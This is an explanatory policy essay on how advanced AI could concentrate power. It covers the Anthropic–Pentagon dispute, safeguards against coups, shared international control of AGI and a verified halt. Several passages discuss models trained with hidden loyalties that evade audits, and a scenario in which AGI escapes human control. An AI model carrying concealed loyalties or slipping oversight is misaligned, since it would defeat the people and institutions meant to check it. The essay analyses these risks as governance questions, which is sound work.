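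How much safer a dominant democracy would be depends on whether its democratic institutions survive the transition. Suppose an authoritarian state's dominance would certainly lead to rule by a small group. A democracy's dominance would be one-twentieth as likely to do so if its institutions had a 5% chance of failing, and half as likely if they had a 50% chance.

The history of rich democracies is mostly reassuring. The political scientist Adam Przeworski found in the early 2000s that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975. But in 2020 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although it was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975. An elected government had weakened Hungary's courts and media over several years, without a military coup.

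These countries also had rulers who needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that capable AI and robots would end this dependence. If this is right, a strike like the one that defeated Kapp would achieve little, and the past stability of rich democracies is much weaker evidence of how they would cope with AGI. However, Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it requires machines that can replace almost everyone.

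Oversight can also weaken before AI replaces anyone. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate with it on those requests. Legislators may find it harder to learn what an AI company is building for the president if the president's staff are involved in its answers.

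Even a healthy democracy might treat people in other countries badly. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and nobody else can vote in their elections. In 1943 a famine in Bengal, then under British rule, killed as many as three million people. Britain had a working parliament, but Bengalis could not vote for it. A dominant democracy would still probably be better than a dominant autocracy, since its voters and journalists can object to what it does abroad, but the rest of the world would depend on their goodwill.

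### Companies and governments

Carvalho writes that the important question is "who controls those who control the AI". The people who control it now include company executives as well as governments. He thinks a few AI companies could come to control much of the world's cognitive work, and could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. He also expects governments to draw these companies into the security services because their technology is so important for defence. The companies might then add to the government's power instead of checking it.

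The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, shows how companies and governments can limit each other. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop these two. It thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

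On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work unless it accepted the department's terms within three days. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

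Each side had less power over the other than it might seem. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. But the department continued to seek a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, and by August the government was discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

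The exclusion didn't cripple Anthropic either. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to the Romanian news report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026).

The courts have disagreed about the government's powers. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a law that the majority thought didn't require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The National Law Review's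 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the government might now use this law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

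The government has a serious argument that elected leaders in a democracy should decide how the army fights, and that a company able to veto military operations would itself hold a dangerous amount of power. But a supplier's refusal can protect citizens from surveillance that the law has failed to prohibit. This protection is weak when other suppliers will do the work. It would be much stronger if the government depended on one company, but that company could then make other demands.

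Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for later struggles over AI and power. Such struggles might become less common if companies and officials cooperate more closely. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise on future military technology. He made Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, two of its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued, claiming that the panel broke transparency rules and that defence contractors could influence its advice. A judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She hasn't yet decided whether the panel is lawful.

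### What could prevent a capture?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with a coup. This safeguard would have to withstand a leader who could order the developers to remove it. It would also have to work when the law was in dispute, as it was when Yoon claimed that the constitution allowed him to declare martial law. The Washington ruling creates a further difficulty, since if a government can exclude a model because it might refuse orders, it could exclude models that would refuse to take part in a coup.

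They also propose auditing models for hidden loyalties. Auditors who could only question a finished model might never guess what would trigger the hidden behaviour. They would have a better chance if they could inspect the training data and see who had changed it, but companies guard this information closely. The audits would also need legal force, which the White House accord of September 2026 lacks.

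A government could buy its military AI from several independent companies. If three companies each supplied a third of a robot army, a hidden loyalty in one company's robots wouldn't give the plotters a majority. But this safeguard would fail if all three had trained their systems on the outputs of the same compromised model. It would also do little against a president who dropped every supplier that imposed limits.

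Splitting command of the robots among several officials would help against such a president, if no one official could command enough of them to seize power. But a government under attack may want decisions within minutes. The United States chose speed over shared command for nuclear weapons when it let the president order their use alone.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest sharing the best AI systems with more institutions. A legislature or court with AI as capable as the president's would be better able to detect a plot and respond to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. Plotters in one country would then not control everything they needed. However, wider access would give spies and thieves more places to attack, and it could give more people dangerous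 capabilities.

Courts can enforce all these rules, but they may be too slow to stop a coup, which could be over in days. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling in California within a month of Trump's order, but it waited six months for the final judgment, and the Washington case remains unsettled. Safeguards would therefore have to be in place before anyone tried to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be possible only before an intelligence explosion. Afterwards, the winners might no longer need anyone else's consent.

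## Can shared control or a balance of power avoid both dangers?

Governments might avoid both a race and rule by a single state if they agreed to share control of advanced AI before any of them had won. But the weaker partners would need a way to stop the strongest one even after it had pulled ahead, which is hard to arrange. The main options are a coalition of allies, joint control by the United States and China, and a broad international body. The table compares them with leadership by one country.

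| Arrangement | Speed of decision | Pressure to race | Exposure to capture | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national leader | Fast | High while a rival is close | Capturing one government is enough | Easy for the leader, very hard for anyone else |
| Coalition of allies | Fast where the leader has a majority, slower where it needs partners' votes | Low among members, still high towards outsiders | Plotters must also get past the partners' vetoes | Partners can leave or withhold supplies, but this matters less as the leader grows stronger |
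| Joint US-China control | Slow, since either can veto | Low unless one cheats or a third country catches up | Both governments must fail, or collude | Either can leave, but other countries have no say |
| Broad international body | Slowest | Low if both leading states join, otherwise little changed | Many governments must fail, unless a few hold all the chips | Hard to amend, easy for a strong state to ignore |

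Nobody has tried any of the shared arrangements on AI, so comparisons between them rest on judgements about incentives. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. America's partners would probably insist on checks that made a dictatorship less likely, and their pooled resources might give the project a longer lead and more time to pause. But a coalition would be more bureaucratic than an American project, and more people could leak its secrets. A United Nations project would have more legitimacy, but it would be harder to set up, and the Security Council could paralyse it. The biggest disadvantage of a coalition is that China would be less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict.

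### RAND's eight scenarios

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures that differ in how many actors develop AGI and who gains from it. They chose the scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers.

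| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | A coalition of democracies leads | The US government controls the best AGI and decides who gets access |
| America's adversaries | China reaches parity in a second cold war | China leads because AGI suits authoritarian rule |
| Neither side | AGI spreads to many states, companies and other groups | AGI systems escape human control |
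| Nobody, because development stops | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | China, fearing permanent decline, takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan |

Each outcome appears in both columns because Pavel and colleagues built the scenarios that way, so the table isn't evidence that concentration makes no difference. The assumptions behind each scenario are more informative. The coalition of democracies succeeds in a world where AGI doesn't favour attack over defence. In the scenario where the US government takes control, AI finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them, so letting everyone have it would be dangerous. Cost also affects who can have AGI, since only large companies and states can build it if it's expensive, and nobody can stop it from spreading if it's cheap.

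Pavel and colleagues classify the escape of AGI from human control as a case of centralised development. This is questionable, because in their scenario several companies race and deploy AI too hastily, and a project with no competitors would have less reason to rush. RAND's two axes also leave out the speed of progress, which affects how long governments have to respond. A study by the European think tank CFG sorts its five scenarios by both speed and concentration.

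### How Intelsat shared power

Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as proof that several governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it chose partners to achieve a quick success in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would have served mainly rich countries.

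Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60%. When a country joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total. This guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, enough to block any decision.

But the United States couldn't make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed US votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. On some matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but couldn't block it permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. In practice, most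 decisions were unanimous.

The founders signed only interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. New members alone could have reduced the American share by only about ten percentage points, so the larger loss of power came from the renegotiation. American officials had expected this loss and accepted it in return for a quick agreement and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite.

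Forethought concludes that an AGI project could start as the satellite organization Intelsat did, with a few allies, weighted votes and interim rules. The Intelsat agreements took only two years to negotiate, partly because the United States kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it feared the Soviet Union would cause delays. But AGI would have far more military value than satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it. America's allies would also have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, when they had no technology that the United States needed.

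### An Intelsat for AGI

Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, a multinational project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules on training AI, whether or not they were members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

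A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AGI, what values it has, when to deploy it and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. According to Forethought's summary, they would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

The second requirement, the consent of six founders, is essential. If companies bought the full 23% of shares that carry no votes, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. Without the consent requirement, it could then make every major decision alone, and even rewrite the treaty. Forethought's draft treaty omits this requirement.

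Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the project after AGI had been built. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the AI model's parameters and divide them among the founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Cryptographers have known how to do this since Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). But the project would have to unlock the parameters to run the model, and someone in the data centre could copy them then. The shutdown switches would also have to work even if the soldiers guarding the machines opposed a shutdown.

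Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training their own frontier models would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members wouldn't use it to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that didn't agree from AI-related trade. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as there would otherwise be, to get well ahead of competitors. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development.

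A reader in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multilateral project could keep its technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a simpler arrangement in which companies build AGI under government rules and investors worldwide can own shares in them. This might be more practical if AGI is near, because the companies already exist. But foreign shareholders would have little protection if the host government seized the company, so the plan also depends on making seizure less likely.

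### A verified halt

Another option is to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so that nobody has to decide who controls it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. The halt could last for decades.

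The United States and China would have to sign first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The agreement therefore aims for worldwide membership, but at first only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections.

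The limits apply to the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

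Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10²².

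This limit would soon become useless if research continued. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach in six days a capability that once took them four years. The agreement would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only permitted techniques. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, which would make the ban easier to enforce.

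Members of the agreement would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to a country that refused to sign. If that country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that believed this might attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country and start the kind of war that a halt is partly meant to prevent.

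The two main signatories might also cheat. In RAND's treaty scenario, the United States and China both keep developing powerful AI in secret because inspections are patchy and neither trusts the other. The inspections MIRI proposes would be much stricter, and therefore harder to accept. Chatham House thinks China can't currently agree to let outsiders examine confidential models and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it could do so by domestic law.

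Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with transparency measures. So far, the two governments have agreed to little more than a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between them and finds that growing shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

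A halt would also give governments new powers to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up in control of superintelligence. If they are right, monitoring chips is the smaller danger. But the agreement leaves most existing chips in place, so a country that broke it openly could move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but many useful applications would be lost.

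### The case for keeping power dispersed

Some people would rather prevent anyone from getting so much power than design an institution to restrain whoever has it. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. If defence is easy, small countries can stay safe without a dominant state to protect them. In RAND's most hopeful scenario, widespread access to AGI helps society resist cyberattacks. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience partly because it leaves decision-makers with more options, whoever leads in AI.

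Wider access to computing power and models would also make it harder for one government to cut other countries off from AI. A country with its own data centres and a copy of a good open-weight model could keep running the AI systems that its hospitals and power grid rely on during a dispute with the United States or China.

The main objection is that dangerous capabilities would spread along with useful ones. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to favour attackers so strongly that defence is impractical, and biological weapons may be an example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. If defenders have a three-month head start with an AI that finds software flaws, and repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 12.5% of the originally vulnerable systems are still exposed when attackers get the same AI. If defenders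 repair only a quarter of the remaining systems each month, about 42% are still exposed.

This objection is much stronger against publishing a model than against selling access to one. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. But it could also cut off a whole country, which is what advocates of dispersal want to prevent. Governments could reduce this conflict by publishing models that are useful for defence and restricting access to the few most dangerous capabilities, if developers can separate the two.

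Spreading power among more states also increases the number of governments that must agree to any limit on AI. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a limit, two would both accept it 81% of the time, but twenty would all accept it only 12% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so a deal between the largest powers would bring in many others. Chatham House warns that the United Nations, which works by consensus, could adopt rules so weak that nobody objects to them.

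### What middle powers can do

Middle powers have more economic weight than influence over AI. According to the figures Davidson uses, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about as much as the United States. But all countries other than the United States and China have a combined share of only about 18% of the world's AI compute, a quarter of the American share.

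Forethought lists several threats that other countries could use to get a share in an American project. They could threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or build their own joint AGI project, as European countries did in aviation with Airbus. They might not have to carry out these threats, because Forethought's proposal requires so little of the United States. Another threat on the list, supplying China instead, would make the race more dangerous.

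Middle powers would negotiate better as a group. In the early 1960s, European governments considered building a rival to Intelsat, realised that they lacked the technology and negotiated together for the best terms available. Later, a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis for the permanent agreement. Forethought suggests that democracies should form a coalition before they approach the United States. Otherwise, the United States could offer the Netherlands or Japan a separate deal and leave the others with little leverage.

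Chatham House finds that most middle powers currently care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it. They have joined arrangements such as the American-led Pax Silica, which is based on shared interests in supply chains rather than democratic values. Such a coalition could become a bargaining group, because its members control things the United States needs. But it would have to act early, since its influence will shrink once the United States can make its own advanced chips or has enough of them to build AGI.

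### Why would a leader accept limits?

Each arrangement works best with a particular distribution of power. A US-China halt depends on the two countries having almost all frontier capability, as they do now. It would achieve little if a dozen countries could build frontier models. A coalition of allies can restrain its leading member only while that country needs its partners' factories. A body with broad membership would be most useful if many countries had the technology, but that is also when agreement would be hardest.

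John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of major wars sometimes choose to limit their own power. Doing so makes weaker states more willing to accept the new order, so the leading state spends less on enforcing it. The institutions it sets up may also protect its interests after its power declines. The United States had this second reason for restraint in 1964, since everyone expected other countries to catch up in satellites. A state that expects AI to make its dominance permanent would have no such reason to limit its power.

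A leading state would have more reason to accept limits while it was still unsure of winning. In a hypothetical example, the United States and China can either race for a prize worth 100 or divide it. Racing has a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the whole prize, and sharing has a 5% chance. If there is no disaster, the United States has a 60% chance of winning the race, so it expects 48 from racing (80% of 60). It should therefore accept any share above about 51, since 95% of 51 is also about 48.

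| US chance of winning the race | Smallest share the US accepts | Smallest share China accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 | 42 |
| 60% | 51 | 34 |
| 90% | 76 | 8 |

The two minimum shares always add up to about 84 out of 100, so both countries can gain from a deal even when one is far ahead. But China's bargaining position gets much worse as the American lead grows, and once the United States has won and the danger of disaster has passed, it gains nothing by sharing. A deal also requires both governments to believe that racing is more dangerous than sharing. If they thought the risks were the same, the minimum shares would add up to 100, leaving nothing to gain from a deal.

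Governments that fear losing more than they want to dominate would accept even smaller shares while the result was uncertain, but a president who is sure of winning has no such fear. Forethought thinks American leaders would be more willing to pay for an international project if they believed an intelligence explosion was possible, but they might also become more eager to win.

### What could bind it later?

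An expiry date can make an agreement easier to sign, but it favours whoever expects to be stronger when the agreement ends. Intelsat's interim rules favoured the United States, which wanted to keep them for as long as possible. The Europeans benefited from the expiry date because they expected to have more bargaining power once the American lead had shrunk. Forethought proposes that countries negotiate permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but by then the United States might no longer need its partners. The partners would be safer if the interim rules stayed in force until everyone agreed on new ones, so that the United States couldn't escape the rules by refusing to negotiate.

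The right to withdraw creates the same problem. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. The treaty allowed this, and Russia couldn't prevent it. An AI agreement with a similar clause would let the leading state leave when the limits became inconvenient.

Dividing vetoes among members helps only if the rules make clear what happens when they disagree. Under MIRI's agreement, the halt continues unless the United States and China both agree to change it, so neither could legally restart development alone. But either could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed. In Forethought's project, a single founder with a shutdown switch could threaten to use it unless the others granted some unrelated concession. One compromise would let any founder stop the project for a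 month but require six to extend the stoppage.

A leading state would find it harder to escape control over chips than to break a promise, because it can't run AI without chips. If its stock would otherwise double every year, then one year after being cut off from new chips it would have half as many as it would have had, and after two years a quarter. That is a serious penalty over several years but a weak one during an intelligence explosion, when a few months could decide the outcome.

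Partners could respond faster if chips stopped working unless several governments renewed a licence every month. The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would go first, but governments could install these locks on both sides' chips at the same time. Scher and colleagues doubt that such controls would work on chips whose location is unknown, because the owner could refuse to update the software. Inspectors would therefore have to find existing chips before the locks could work, and most of them are in the United States.
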